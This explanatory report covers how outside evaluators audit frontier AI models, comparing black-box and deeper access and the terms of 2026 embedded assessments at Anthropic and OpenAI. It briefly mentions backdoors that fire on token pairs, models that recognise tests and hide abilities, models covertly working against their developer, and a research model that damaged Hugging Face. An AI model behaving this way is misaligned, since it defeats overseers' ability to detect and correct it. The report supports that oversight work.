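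*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than query access. For example, if a backdoor makes a model misbehave only after a certain pair of tokens, an auditor would have 10 billion pairs to try in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Auditors with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would weaken a refusal most, instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden, and study the activations for signs that the model has recognised a test. Training data and internal test results can help them decide where to look first.

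The two positions are compatible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the starting point and examines when auditors need more. Queries are often enough for hiring scores, because the applicant is affected only by the system's output, but they are not enough for weapons, backdoors or deliberate deception. The paper goes too far when it describes black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a provider could serve an auditor a different model from the one its customers use.

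Greater access brings the risk of leaks that Brundage described. An auditor such as METR is also an obvious target for thieves because it works inside several rival companies. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its publicly reachable systems. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information.

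The risk added by outside auditors depends on how they get access. If 500 employees already have similar access, six auditors working on the developer's machines under the same rules increase the number of people with access by 1.2%. Sending the weights to an auditor's office would be much riskier, because the auditor would need security as good as the developer's.

Developers had tried several intermediate arrangements before they invited evaluators inside. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, including some with fewer safeguards. For an open-weight model, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat costly experiments, and it changed some of the experiments in response to their feedback. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the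 models' raw reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report.

In each of these arrangements, the developer kept some control over what the public could learn. The participants in METR's exercise approved which confidential information METR could disclose. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, and treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. Such terms protect trade secrets, but they also allow a company to withhold embarrassing findings, and readers cannot tell which has happened.

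### What have embedded evaluators been given?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

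OpenAI announced its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI chose METR and three research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
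|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
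| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Transluce controls the text, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results about internal-only models |

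METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

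Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule might well keep an employee with a serious complaint silent. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

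Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding, but it lets the company decide whether some evidence becomes public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, its complete report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see the finding. The work would still have value because the committee could act on it, but outsiders could not check whether the committee did.

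Even so, these terms are better than those of 2025. Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge which conclusions the report can support. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, chiefly because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but insists that it does not meet the September pledge.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further concern. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing and workspace. Anthropic will directly fund an evaluation by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess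 a company with which they have other significant business. Even evaluators who take no money depend on the developer to invite them back, and they could lose access after a harsh report unless a law or a regulator guarantees it.

None of the announced assessments covers how models treat people of different groups. Outsiders can test this with matched CVs and an ordinary account, but they have no proof that the model they tested is the one that will score next month's applicants. So far, customers using a model hosted by its provider mostly have to rely on the provider's assurance that it is.
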